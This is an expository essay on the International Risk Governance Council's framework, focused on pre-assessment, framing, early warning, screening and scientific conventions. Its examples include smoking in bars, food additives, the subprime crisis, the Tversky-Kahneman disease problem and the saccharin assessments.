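# Pre-Assessment and Concern Assessment in the IRGC Risk Governance Framework

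## The IRGC risk governance framework in outline

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit foundation that existed from 2003 to 2023, studied how governments, companies and other bodies deal with risks to health, safety, the environment and society. In 2005 it published a general framework for handling risks, chiefly those that experts understand poorly, that people dispute, or that no single authority can deal with alone. The framework begins with pre-assessment, in which the people involved settle what the problem is and how to study it. It then pairs the usual technical estimate of harm with a concern assessment, a social-science study of how people see the risk and what worries them about it. Older risk management schemes had mostly gone straight from the technical estimate to choosing measures.

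### The council and its white paper

The idea for the council came out of informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland at the start of the century. According to *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a history by former participants, these leaders thought many risks needed a broader approach than ordinary management. They called this approach governance. The word covers all the actors, rules and procedures, public and private, through which a society gathers information about a risk and decides what to do.

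Charles Kleiber, then the Swiss state secretary for education and research, was a driving force behind the foundation. Its early funders included the Swiss government, the insurer Swiss Re and the French utility EDF. In 2012, after a government review of the council's contribution, it moved from Geneva to EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, which then supplied most of its funding. The council closed in 2023, which Morgan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding other funders for a body that was part university centre and part think tank, with an international audience. Its remaining assets went to an energy laboratory at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research centre.

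The council's first work programme, set in 2004, included a strand on the core concepts of risk governance. Ortwin Renn, an environmental sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, led that strand and wrote the white paper that the IRGC published in 2005. The main body of the paper became the first chapter of Renn and Walker's 2008 book *Global Risk Governance*, which also includes critical reviews and case studies.

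The chapter *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008) names the IRGC itself as the primary reader. The council wanted one vocabulary and one set of steps so that it could compare its projects across very different kinds of risk. Existing guidance was little help because it disagreed on basics, such as whether deciding which risks are acceptable belongs under assessment or management. Renn hoped that outsiders would also use the framework after a period of testing, but as a "default option" from which they could and should depart where a case required it. The framework is limited to physical consequences for human life, health and the natural and built environment, along with any financial, social or psychological effects that accompany them. A footnote allows for extending it to risks that are financial, social or political from the start.

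### What the older sequence left out

In the older sequence, scientists estimated how likely and how severe a harm was, and managers then chose a response. Communication often came last, to explain the decision to the public. For smoking in bars, epidemiologists would estimate how much disease the smoke causes among staff and customers, and a health ministry would then set a ventilation standard or ban smoking. Nobody had the job of asking which harms the estimate should cover or why smoke in bars was a matter for the ministry at all, or of studying how the staff, the smokers and the owner viewed the issue.

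Renn thought the second gap mattered because people act mainly on their perceptions rather than on the facts as analysts understand them. Their reactions can also cause further losses that may extend far beyond the direct harm, such as liability claims, higher insurance costs or a collapse of confidence in the responsible agency. So he put pre-assessment before the technical estimate and concern assessment beside it. He also put a separate step between gathering knowledge and taking action, to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

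### Hazards, risks and two kinds of claim

The white paper defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with it. Tobacco smoke is a hazard even in an empty room. A risk is an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something people value, a definition Renn took from 1985 work by Kates and colleagues. For a waitress in a smoky bar, the risk is the chance that she will fall ill after breathing the smoke for ten years. It depends on her exposure and vulnerability as well as on the smoke. An extractor fan lowers the risk by reducing her exposure, but the smoke itself remains just as hazardous. Under this definition, consequences can be good or bad, depending on what people value, but the IRGC deals mostly with bad ones.

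Renn describes risks as mental constructs and "not real phenomena". Illness and death are real, and the experience of them ties the idea of risk to the world. But a risk is a picture of future harm that people construct, and it makes sense only to someone who believes that action now could prevent that harm. One can count the trees or houses in a town but not its risks, because almost any activity could lead to countless bad outcomes and people have to choose which ones to attend to. Renn writes that what one person calls a risk, another may see as an act of God and a third as an opportunity. The owner of the bar, for example, may see mainly the trade that smokers bring.

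Renn separates claims about evidence from claims about values, and so avoids the view that any statement about a risk is as good as any other. An evidence claim concerns causes and effects, such as how many more bar workers will fall ill if smoking continues. A value claim concerns what is good, acceptable or tolerable, such as whether that number is too high, given the pleasure and freedom of the smokers.

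In a footnote he concedes that neither kind is entirely free of the other, since researchers rely on norms and conventions when they gather evidence, and people's values rest partly on assumptions about the facts. He also takes no side in the dispute between realists and constructivists over whether evidence depicts reality or only human ideas about it. He defends the distinction on practical grounds. Anyone choosing between a fan and a ban has to ask what each would lead to and which result is preferable, and the two answers need different kinds of justification. A medical study can support the first answer but cannot supply the second, although it can show whether the smoke violates a value that people already hold, such as safety at work.

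The argument holds up reasonably well, since it requires only that the two questions differ, not that facts be free of values. It helps less with a word like "adverse", which looks like a measurement but includes a judgement. Renn would have scientists and managers agree on such words before the assessment and tell everyone else what they agreed.

### From pre-assessment to management

**Pre-assessment** begins with unsorted material, such as complaints from bar staff, a newspaper story and a denial from the trade association. Its four components are framing, early warning, screening and the choice of scientific conventions. In the bar example, participants would decide whether smoke is a question of manners or of workplace health, whose health counts, which agency takes the case and how to measure exposure. They would then pass on a research brief, along with any disagreements they could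 not resolve.

**Risk appraisal** starts from that brief and gathers the knowledge needed for a judgement. It has two stages, risk assessment and concern assessment. In the first, natural and technical scientists estimate the physical harm. They establish what smoke does to the body and how the effect grows with the dose, then how much smoke people breathe and how vulnerable they are. From this they estimate the risk, ideally as a probability distribution over the possible consequences. In the second, social scientists and economists use surveys, focus groups and economic models to study what people associate with the risk and what its social and economic effects might be. They might find that waitresses resent a danger they cannot avoid, that owners fear losing income, or that smokers are ready to protest.

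Both stages consist of research. Renn excludes direct negotiation with interested parties from appraisal and would involve them at this point only if their knowledge would improve the findings. The appraisal team may suggest measures but does not choose among them.

Appraisal also includes reporting how good the knowledge is, and Renn divides the difficulties into complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Complexity means that causes are hard to trace, as when bar workers also breathe traffic fumes and some smoke at home. Uncertainty covers gaps in the data, errors in models, chance variation and ignorance. Ambiguity, in a narrower sense than in everyday English, means that people accept the same evidence but reach different legitimate interpretations of it, or of what is tolerable.

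Renn uses the term interpretative ambiguity for cases where experts interpret the same finding differently. If tests found a brief change in the lungs after a smoky shift, for example, one expert might call it damage and another a passing response. Normative ambiguity concerns which risks people should tolerate, and one of Renn's examples is smoking. Scientists know the relation between dose and effect well, yet some countries leave the choice to the consumer while others try to reduce smoking or ban it. A risk that presents none of these difficulties is "simple", though it can still be large. Renn puts car accidents in this class. Peter Sutherland, head of group risk at Insurance Australia Group, wrote in a foreword to the 2008 book that the scheme was so logical he was surprised nobody, to his knowledge, had introduced it before.

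**Characterisation and evaluation** use the findings to judge whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. Risk characterisation, the evidence-based part, summarises the estimates and their margins of error, the concerns, the social and economic effects, and some options for dealing with the risk. Risk evaluation, the value-based part, weighs this profile against the benefits of the activity, possible substitutes and political priorities, so two countries with identical figures on smoke in bars could reach different judgements. A risk is acceptable if it is so low that it need not be reduced further. It is tolerable if the activity is worth pursuing for its benefits but requires reasonable efforts to make it safer. If the risk is intolerable, society should abandon or replace its source or, where that is impossible, as with earthquakes, reduce exposure and vulnerability.

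Renn has the assessors lead the judgement when people agree on values and differ only over how to interpret the evidence, and the risk managers lead when people differ over values, which the managers must then organise a discussion of. He notes that American regulators tend to combine characterisation and evaluation, while European ones tend to separate them, particularly for food. He takes no position on whether one organisation or two should do the work, but he insists on keeping the two tasks distinct. The full procedure is justified only where important groups are in conflict over whether a risk is tolerable.

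**Management** starts from the verdict and the information behind it. Managers draw up options for the bar, such as fans, separate rooms, a tax, warning notices or a ban. They check each for effectiveness, cost, side effects, fairness and public acceptance, then choose what to do, carry it out and monitor the results. Monitoring provides information for a new round. If smokers move to the pavement and the neighbours start to complain, that is a new signal for pre-assessment.

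The IRGC's short outline of the framework adds three **cross-cutting aspects**: communication, stakeholder engagement and attention to context. Communication includes exchanges between assessors and managers as well as with the public. Stakeholders are organised groups that will be affected by the risk or the measures against it. Renn would involve few of them when the case is simple and open the discussion to the wider public when it is highly ambiguous. Context includes the capacity of the responsible organisations and a country's political habits, so the same findings about smoke may be handled through open confrontation in one place and closed negotiation in another.

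### First in logic, not always in time

Renn places pre-assessment logically before assessment and management, but not as a stage that everyone must complete before research starts. Its components have no fixed order, and a warning sign may turn up before anyone has framed the problem. In an emergency, managers may have to act before any assessment. For example, a hospital might forbid smoking on a ward the morning after a fire, without first assessing the risk.

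Pre-assessment still comes first logically, because any assessment presupposes answers to the questions that pre-assessment raises, whether or not anyone has stated them. An epidemiologist who counts only lung cancers among bar staff has already left out heart disease and the smell of smoke on a customer's coat. Participants may also have to return to these questions late in the process. For highly ambiguous risks, Renn wants them to ask again whether they face a risk problem or a disagreement about lifestyle and the kind of future people want.

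### The 2017 revision

A revised summary, IRGC (2017), kept the sequence of steps but changed some of the wording and arrangement. Communication, which an earlier IRGC summary had listed as the last of five linked phases, became one of the three cross-cutting aspects. The revision kept the older diagram's division between generating knowledge about a risk and deciding what to do about it. It supported clearly separating responsibility for appraisal from responsibility for management, with both groups taking part in the remaining elements. It also listed typical failures at each step, such as missing warnings or excluding some stakeholders. An appendix describes a 2012 version by Klinke and Renn that put more weight on learning and adaptation, but the main diagram does not adopt it.

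Under the revised definition, risk includes both how badly an event or activity may affect something people value and how uncertain those effects are. The uncertainty may be about the type of consequence, its likelihood, its severity, or when and where it occurs. The revision makes it clearer that people may not know what kind of harm to expect, let alone how probable it is.

The 2017 revision also changed the meaning of "risk characterisation". In the 2005 text, the term refers to the evidence-based half of the judgement on acceptability. In the 2017 diagram, it refers to the last part of risk assessment, and the evidence-based half of the judgement is called "knowledge characterisation". The revision bases the sorting of risks into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous on what appraisal has found, whereas Renn had wanted a first sorting before assessment began and accepted that later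 findings might overturn it.

The definition of ambiguity also became looser. The 2017 text attributes ambiguity to divergent perspectives on a risk, including on how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the 2005 definition, a risk is not yet ambiguous when people disagree about its likelihood, because they have not accepted the same evidence. The older definition is more useful because it separates disagreements that further research might settle from those that would persist after it.

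## How an issue comes to be framed as a risk

People can disagree about a risk before there is any evidence to interpret, because they disagree about what the problem is or whether there is one. Renn discusses this as framing, which he defines as selecting and interpreting phenomena as relevant risk topics. For example, people in a town might select smoke in bars from everything that could go wrong there, and interpret it as a danger to staff or a nuisance to customers.

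According to Renn, shared values and systematic reasoning guide which risks a society selects, so the selection is not arbitrary. The values include the belief that each life is worth protecting, and the reasoning concerns which events are likelier. Money and institutions also influence the selection, since governments decide whether to pay for warning systems against improbable disasters. A harm may therefore be missing from the public agenda because nobody has funded a search for it.

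### Who takes part

Renn names four groups that take part in framing. For food, these would be official agencies such as a food standards authority, the industry that produces both the risks and the benefits, the consumer organisations that speak for those affected, and interested bystanders such as the media. These groups often disagree, and Renn treats their conflict as already part of governance. A study of how a country handles a risk should begin with what each group selects as a risk and what kind of problem the group thinks it is.

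He offers three indicators for this:

- whether the groups agree on the goals of the selection rule, the rule for deciding which possible harms to consider at all
- whether they agree on which evidence is relevant
- which frame they choose, for example risk, opportunity or fate

The choice of frame can prevent or delay a risk assessment. Someone who regards floods as fate has little reason to assess them, and a company that regards a new sweetener as an opportunity may study its market before its safety. Renn presents the indicators as rough aids. They can show where groups differ, but not by how much.

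### Shared goals and a shared reading of the evidence

In Renn's account, groups will agree on what counts as a relevant risk only if they regard the rule for selecting risks as legitimate. This requires them to share the underlying goal, which the law often sets, as purity laws do for drinking water. They must also agree on whether present knowledge implies that the hazard affects this goal, and to what degree.

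Renn uses food as an example. Consumers may feel that all artificial additives pose a risk, while the industry may worry more about germs that multiply because people do not know how to store or prepare food. Environmental groups may be concerned about industrial food as opposed to organic food. Renn does not take the example further, but his two conditions help show what kind of disagreement each pair of groups might have.

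Consumers and the industry could agree on the goal of preventing illness from food but disagree about the evidence. A manufacturer might argue that a preservative is harmless at the permitted dose and also limits germs. A consumer organisation might answer that the tests covered each additive alone and were too short. Longer tests of additives in combination could narrow that dispute. They would not resolve the disagreement with consumers whose goal is food free of artificial substances, whether or not those substances make anyone ill.

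Environmental groups may well have a wider goal than food safety from the start. If they also want to protect soil and wildlife, they could accept every figure in a study showing that industrial and organic vegetables are equally safe to eat and still say that it addresses the wrong question. But a group that opposes industrial farming only because it believes pesticide residues cause disease shares the industry's goal of safe food, and new data could change its mind.

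Renn warns that dissent can also come from blending values and evidence badly. An official who hears that "additives are a risk" needs to find out whether the claim is about values or evidence before ordering a study, or the study may settle something nobody was disputing. The two conditions are useful for this diagnosis, but they overlap in practice, since how much proof of safety a group demands depends partly on how much it would mind being wrong. They also offer an agency no guidance on what to do when the goals actually conflict.

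### What a frame settles in advance

The choice of frame limits all of the assessors' later work. The IRGC's 2017 list of pre-assessment questions covers the scope, scale and time horizon of the evaluation, the stakeholders, the existing law and the available scientific methods. The answer to one question often largely determines the answer to the next.

If an agency adopts the industry's view and treats illness from food as a matter of kitchen hygiene, its assessment will cover what happens between the shop and the plate but leave out farms and factories. The typical harm is then food poisoning, which usually appears within days, so assessors have no reason to follow anyone for thirty years. Because the people who cook are best placed to prevent food poisoning, householders become the responsible party and an information campaign the obvious measure. The agency will then look for evidence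 about kitchens, such as outbreak records and bacterial counts. Even an excellent study linking an additive to disease in old age would fall outside the assessment.

The other two concerns lead to different assessments, as these illustrative entries show.

| | Additives | Kitchen hygiene | Industrial farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Ingredients of processed food | Shop to plate | Farm to plate, including soil and wildlife |
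| Time horizon | Decades of eating | Hours to weeks | Decades, including later generations |
| Responsible party | Manufacturers and licensing agencies | Householders | Farmers, retailers and agriculture ministries |
| Admissible evidence | Animal tests, long-term health studies | Outbreak records, bacterial counts | Field studies, residue measurements |

All three assessments could be accurate within their limits and still lead to quite different recommendations. An agency's equipment can also shape how it frames an issue. If its laboratory can only count bacteria, it may come to see food safety as a problem of bacteria. The frame can also change when responsibility moves to another body. In *Primary and secondary reframing*, the social policy scholar Martin Rein describes how one policy domain offloads activities onto another, which by definition reframes a domain's original mission. If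 a health ministry passed responsibility for additives to a trade ministry, officials might start to treat them mainly as a question of market access.

### The subprime crisis

The IRGC illustrates pre-assessment with the American subprime crisis, which began in 2007 with home loans to borrowers with weak credit and led to severe recessions in many countries. In the IRGC's view, critics concentrated on the banks and failing regulation and overlooked other factors. It writes that a pre-assessment "would have framed financial risks as systemic", meaning deeply embedded in the economies of many countries. The pre-assessment would have considered the political pressure to encourage home ownership among poorer households and the opacity of the financial products, as well as weak regulation. The IRGC expects this wider view to produce more integrated solutions than a focus on regulation alone.

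A lender who frames a mortgage as a private credit risk looks at the borrower's income and the price of the house. An assessor who frames it as part of a system also has to ask who bought the debt and what happens to them if many borrowers default together. The IRGC lists this kind of mistake, treating a risk as local when it is much broader, among the typical failures of pre-assessment.

But the account relies on hindsight. The IRGC published it, with its list of causes, ten years after the crisis began, and it offers no evidence from before the crisis that a pre-assessment would have framed the issue this way. Still, the OECD had written about systemic risks in 2003, and Renn took up the term in the 2005 white paper, so someone conducting a pre-assessment in 2006 could have applied it to mortgages.

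Pre-assessment might not have led participants to frame the home loans as a risk. The framework has participants collect different perspectives, but it does not tell them which one to adopt. Lenders, home buyers and politicians who favoured home ownership all had reasons to see the loans as an opportunity, and a pre-assessment that gave these groups a full hearing might have recorded only that view. The example shows what a narrow frame leaves out. To show that pre-assessment leads people to adopt a wider frame, the IRGC would need a case in which participants did so before the losses occurred.

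### The disease experiment

One source Renn cites for his definition of framing is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a famous psychology paper about something narrower. Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes.

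One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

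Since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, the wording should make no difference to someone with consistent preferences. Each student saw only one version, so the evidence is a difference between the groups, not a contradiction in any one person's answers. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the formula the two psychologists later used, in which the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. On that formula, saving 200 lives for certain is worth about 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better.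 For deaths, a certain 400 weighs about 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 weighs about 186, so the gamble looks slightly less bad. These calculations leave out the adjustment people make to probabilities and the extra weight they give to losses, though the extra weight would multiply both figures for deaths equally.

Later researchers have repeatedly found the effect, though it is usually smaller. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that Kühberger summarises, 63 percent of people chose the certain option when the options were worded as gains and 41 percent when they were worded as losses, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places at once, found an effect of 0.60 on Cohen's d, a scale that expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A 2018 meta-analysis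 that corrected for unpublished results found an effect of 0.52, although the figure varied between 0.16 and 0.91 with changes to the task.

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*) put the disease framing problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. They found an effect of 0.69, which varied considerably between countries. They recruited people through social media and almost three quarters were women, so the sample does not represent those countries' populations. They also found no link between the framing effect and how far people said they were following safety measures, which is a reason for caution about inferring behaviour from questionnaire choices.

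Part of the effect comes from incomplete descriptions. The phrase "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. In most earlier studies that spelled out both numbers, the effect disappeared. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, participants gambled in 23.8 percent of choices about gains and 47.5 percent of choices about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent, which removed more than half of the gap. Even with the usual loss wording, participants chose the certain option slightly more than half the time, unlike in 1981.

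### Wording and problem definition

The experiment holds fixed most of what the groups in the food example disagree about. Tversky and Kahneman told the students how many lives were at stake, which two programmes were available and exactly what each would do. The students did not have to decide whether the disease was the government's responsibility, or whether anything besides deaths should count.

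Kühberger distinguishes two kinds of framing, following the political scientist James Druckman. Equivalency framing describes the same outcomes in different words, as in the disease problem. Emphasis framing draws attention to different aspects of an issue, for example by presenting government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. These aspects are not equivalent, so someone can support aid under one description and hesitate under the other without being inconsistent.

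Framing in the white paper is much closer to emphasis framing. Van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse, framing and narrative*, likewise separate experiments on framing effects from studies of how people define an issue. In their example, people might frame news about more oil drilling in the Arctic as an environmental problem, an economic opportunity for the region or an answer to the world's energy needs. All three could be true at once. A worry about additives is a different concern from a worry about kitchen hygiene, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome.

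In policy studies, this broader idea comes partly from the work of Donald Schön and Martin Rein. Their 1994 book *Frame Reflection* deals with disputes that facts rarely resolve, such as those over abortion, welfare and environmental destruction. Schön thought that a frame gives people "a way of getting from data to recommendations" (quoted on the website Laetus in Praesens), a step he called the normative leap. He argued that people who share a frame can settle their differences reasonably, but that someone sufficiently attached to a frame can fit any evidence into it.

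This view is more pessimistic than Renn's. Renn expects groups that share a goal to be able to examine the evidence together, at least in principle, but if Schön is right, even that may fail. After a food poisoning outbreak, a manufacturer may conclude that people need more instruction in cooking, while a critic of factory farming sees proof that the meat was bad to begin with. Better figures on the outbreak might make both more confident.

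Schön and Rein proposed that participants examine their own frames. Rein describes an open process of argument in which people reappraise how they first saw the issue. The claim that reframing can succeed where appeals to fact often fail comes from a summary by the book's publisher, Basic Books, which is not evidence that it does. Van Hulst and colleagues consider the book probably the best-known frame analysis in policy studies, but somewhat outdated. *From policy frames to framing*, a later revision of the approach by van Hulst and Yanow, gives more attention to the identities of the people doing the framing. Identity may help to explain why reappraisal is hard, since a farmer who comes to see modern farming as the hazard also has to change his view of himself.

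The two kinds of framing also call for different remedies. An agency can weaken the effect of wording by stating both the lives saved and the lives lost, but this cannot resolve a dispute about additives and farming, because the parties want answers to different questions.

### Whether framing can come first

There are two objections to framing a problem before assessing it. First, people often learn what the problem is by studying it, so they would be choosing a frame when they know least. Second, whoever convenes the process has power over the frame, because they send the invitations, word the opening question, set the timetable and often pay for the research. For example, a food agency that opens its first meeting by asking how to improve kitchen hygiene has already largely framed the problem as one of hygiene.

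Van Hulst and colleagues describe frames as never neutral, and framing as a process that includes some voices, ideas and interests and excludes others. The IRGC's arrangements allow this kind of selective framing, since those responsible for appraisal and for management both take part in pre-assessment. An agency with a settled view of its own job is therefore involved from the start.

The IRGC has a fairly good reply on timing. Renn describes the components of pre-assessment as "closely interlinked" rather than sequential. In its report on risk governance deficits, the IRGC adds that no single process can suit every risk and society, and that it means the framework to be used flexibly. On this reading, the first frame is a working assumption that participants can revisit when a finding or a new complaint does not fit. Writing a boundary down also makes it easier for people to challenge.

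The reply does less to answer the worry about the convener. The IRGC does tell participants to ask about the power relations between stakeholders and how their views affect the definition of the problem, which may expose a bias. But the convener will often decide whether to revisit the frame, and by then it has spent its money on data that suit the first one. Three years of bacterial counts contain nothing about additives, so the consumers would have to argue for a new assessment without evidence that the old one gave nobody a reason to collect.

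Repeating the steps is a safeguard only if someone other than the convener can demand it, such as a parliament, a court or a consumer organisation with a right to a review. The agency could also publish the frames it rejected and why. This would take little effort and give a later challenger a starting point.

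## Early warning, screening and scientific conventions

Once participants have framed a problem, the next tasks are to watch for signs of it (early warning), send it to the right people (screening) and agree how to study it (scientific conventions). In each task, participants choose which mistakes to risk while they still have little evidence.

### Looking for signs of harm

Renn defines early warning as the systematic search for new hazards, and lists three indicators:

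- unusual events or phenomena
- differences between what models predict and what people observe
- novel activities or events

For a food agency, an unusual event might be a cluster of kidney failures in one town. A difference between model and observation might appear if salmonella cases kept rising after farmers had vaccinated their hens. A novel activity might be the sale of an ingredient that nobody has eaten before, which the agency could notice before anyone fell ill. Comparison with a model works only where a model already exists, so it is better at revealing changes in known hazards than at finding new ones. Renn adds that chance findings and accident reports can also help.

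Familiar risks also need watching when conditions change. The IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) give ageing infrastructure and overconfidence as examples. A search limited to new products and activities would miss an old bridge that now carries heavier lorries. Organisations mostly revise their list of risks after an accident or near miss, after a visible change such as a new regulation, or when they deliberately look ahead. The IRGC recommends looking ahead because in the other cases the organisation can only react.

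Renn gives two reasons why people miss warning signs. Institutions may make too little effort to collect and interpret them, or the people who look for them may communicate badly with those who could act. His example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which was set off by an earthquake off Sumatra and killed more than 200,000 people. Countries around the Pacific had run a tsunami warning system for decades, but the Indian Ocean had none. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, so a warning could have saved many people there, though people on the nearest coast of Sumatra had far less time. For Renn, the disaster showed the gap between being able to have a warning system and deciding to install or use one.

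A sign can also reach the right people and still have no effect. Engineers at Kodak, then the leading maker of photographic film, developed digital technology as early as the 1970s. According to the IRGC, people inside the company raised the alarm several times, but large profits from film gave managers little reason to invest in something else, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012. The managers already had the information, so better communication would not have solved the problem.

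### False alarms and misses

An agency could catch almost every hazard by treating every unusual report as a warning, but it would spend most of its time on false alarms. Many emerging risks fade without causing damage. People may also stop responding to warnings after several evacuations for tsunamis that never arrive.

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 signals a year, of which 20 point to real hazards. Its staff use a lenient rule that catches 90 percent of the real hazards and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless signals. They catch 18 hazards, miss 2 and raise 99 false alarms. Only 18 of the 117 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real, even though the rule seems accurate. Because the base rate of real hazards is low, with 99 harmless signals for every real one, a small error rate among the harmless signals produces most of the alarms. If only 2 of the 2,000 signals pointed to real hazards,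 fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real.

A stricter rule might catch 60 percent of the hazards and wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless signals. The agency would then raise about 20 false alarms instead of 99, but it would miss 8 hazards instead of 2. That is 79 fewer false alarms and 6 more misses, so the lenient rule is better if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is probably far higher for a tsunami, but it may well be lower for a mislabelled biscuit.

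Choosing between the two rules requires some view of these costs, which the data on signals do not provide. Better instruments or a second check on each alarm could reduce both kinds of error at once, but they cost money, and there may be no time for a second check when the wave is two hours away.

### Sorting risks and choosing a route

After a signal has raised an alarm, screening determines who deals with it and how thoroughly. Renn would first ask whether any screening procedure exists, and then what criteria it uses. He names hazard potential (how much harm something could do), persistence (how long it lasts) and ubiquity (how widely it occurs), and leaves the list open. A pesticide that lasts for decades and turns up in every river, for example, would rank high on persistence and ubiquity.

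An agency can often judge these properties before it knows how much of the substance people take in. But they describe the hazard more than the risk, so screening may prioritize a dangerous substance in a sealed factory. Renn gives no cut-off points and no rule for weighing a persistent but mild hazard against a short-lived, severe one.

Public regulators often use screening to send a risk to a particular agency or an existing procedure. Companies may write one protocol for all risks with a similar cause, or look for the cheapest mix of prevention and insurance. Renn also wants separate criteria for known risks and emergencies, and others for identifying and measuring social concerns. A risk could therefore need little new toxicology but still need a full study of why people object to it.

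Assessors may cut short either the risk assessment or the concern assessment if the risk seems less severe. Renn also notes that they may not need a detailed estimate of a hazard if they can prevent exposure to it. In food safety, managers commission a risk assessment only after deciding that it is possible and necessary, according to a guide from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

Legislators sometimes decide in advance that a shortened risk assessment is enough. The Delaney clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Officials applying it must show that an additive is a carcinogen, but they do not have to estimate how many people it will harm. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research agency of Congress, discussed the clause in its 1981 report *Assessment of Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks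 From the Environment*.

OTA also described proposals to sort carcinogens by the size of the risk. Regulators might ignore a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 100,000, always act on one above about 1 in 100, and weigh costs and benefits in between. For the 220 million Americans of the time, a risk of 1 in 100,000 meant 2,200 cancers over their lifetimes, or about 30 a year. Ten such risks would together amount to 1 in 10,000. Because estimates might be wrong by a factor of 100, a risk judged negligible could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

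Applying a screen of this kind requires the same estimate that screening was meant to make unnecessary. Cruder criteria avoid this problem but create another. If an agency wrongly dismisses a substance at this stage, nobody studies it, so the agency's own files will contain no evidence of the mistake. Reassessing a random sample of dismissed cases would give at least a rough idea of how often this happens.

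### Risk assessment policy

Renn connects screening with what the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards run jointly by FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO), calls "risk assessment policy". The Codex defines this as "documented guidelines on the choice of options and associated judgments" for use at decision points in a risk assessment (quoted in Hartley, 2014). Besides sorting risks, the policy covers which harms assessors consider and how they treat the evidence, so it overlaps with Renn's scientific conventions.

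Under the Codex rules, risk managers set the policy before the assessment begins, and they consult the assessors and all other interested parties. The timing matters because someone who already knows the results can pick the assumptions that suit them.

Millstone and colleagues (2008), in *Risk-assessment policies*, examined practice at Codex and in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Argentina. They concluded that every authority has a risk assessment policy and can choose only whether to make its judgements openly or implicitly. This is plausible, but they had assumed from the start that official assessments always involve such judgements, so the study illustrates the point more than it tests it. WHO's *Paper by Millstone et al. (2008)* (2009), an item in a technical report, noted differences between their account and the actual practice of the expert committee that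 advises Codex on food additives.

Erik Millstone, of the University of Sussex, has since become more critical. Millstone (2026), in *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*, divides these policies into substantive, procedural and interpretative ones, which roughly concern which effects to study, how to run the assessment and how to read the evidence. He says all Codex members agreed in 2007 that their risk managers would give assessors such guidance in advance, but governments in Europe and the United States have mostly failed to do so. Scientists then make the choices themselves, some while working as paid consultants to the companies whose products they assess.

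Millstone's main example is the sweetener aspartame, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed in 2013. By his count, EFSA treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that found no sign of harm, and none of the 73 that did. The count alone cannot prove bias, because the studies that suggested harm may have been worse. A reader would need to check whether EFSA applied the same quality criteria to both groups, which is much easier if the agency publishes its criteria before it reads the studies.

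### What assessors have to agree on

Renn lists nine kinds of scientific convention. Several came into play in assessments of saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats.

The **definition of an adverse effect** determines what assessors look for. In food safety, they often start from the highest dose at which a study found no adverse effect and set a daily limit well below it. In its *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* (2024), EFSA chose reduced body weight in animals as the relevant adverse effect, although many people use sweeteners to try to lose weight. The 1995 limit was based on the bladder tumours, according to Food Safety Magazine. In comparable units, the permitted daily amount rose from 3.8 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or from 266 to 630 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person.

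The **selection rule**, which also belongs to framing, limits which harms assessors study. The **aggregation rule** combines those harms on one scale. Suppose one preservative causes ten deaths a year among people in their eighties, while another kills nobody but gives 1,000 young adults a chronic bowel disease. The first is worse if assessors count deaths, but the second is worse if they count years of healthy life lost.

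Assessors also choose testing and detection methods, such as whether to use genomics to study modified plants. For concern assessment, they need valid and reliable ways to measure perceptions and concerns. They must decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and whether a worry that people mention only when prompted counts as a concern. Renn thus recognises that social scientists depend on prior judgements as much as toxicologists do.

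Assessors need rules for extrapolating results from animals to humans. Because a mouse is much smaller than a person, they have to decide what counts as an equal dose. OTA compared four ways of scaling the dose, including by body weight and by surface area, and found that the choice could change the estimated human risk up to fortyfold.

An animal result may not apply to humans. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment*, a 1996 review, noted that saccharin consistently produced bladder tumours only in male rats that received it from birth for their whole lives. According to California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that the mechanism behind these tumours did not apply to humans because rat urine differs in composition from human urine.

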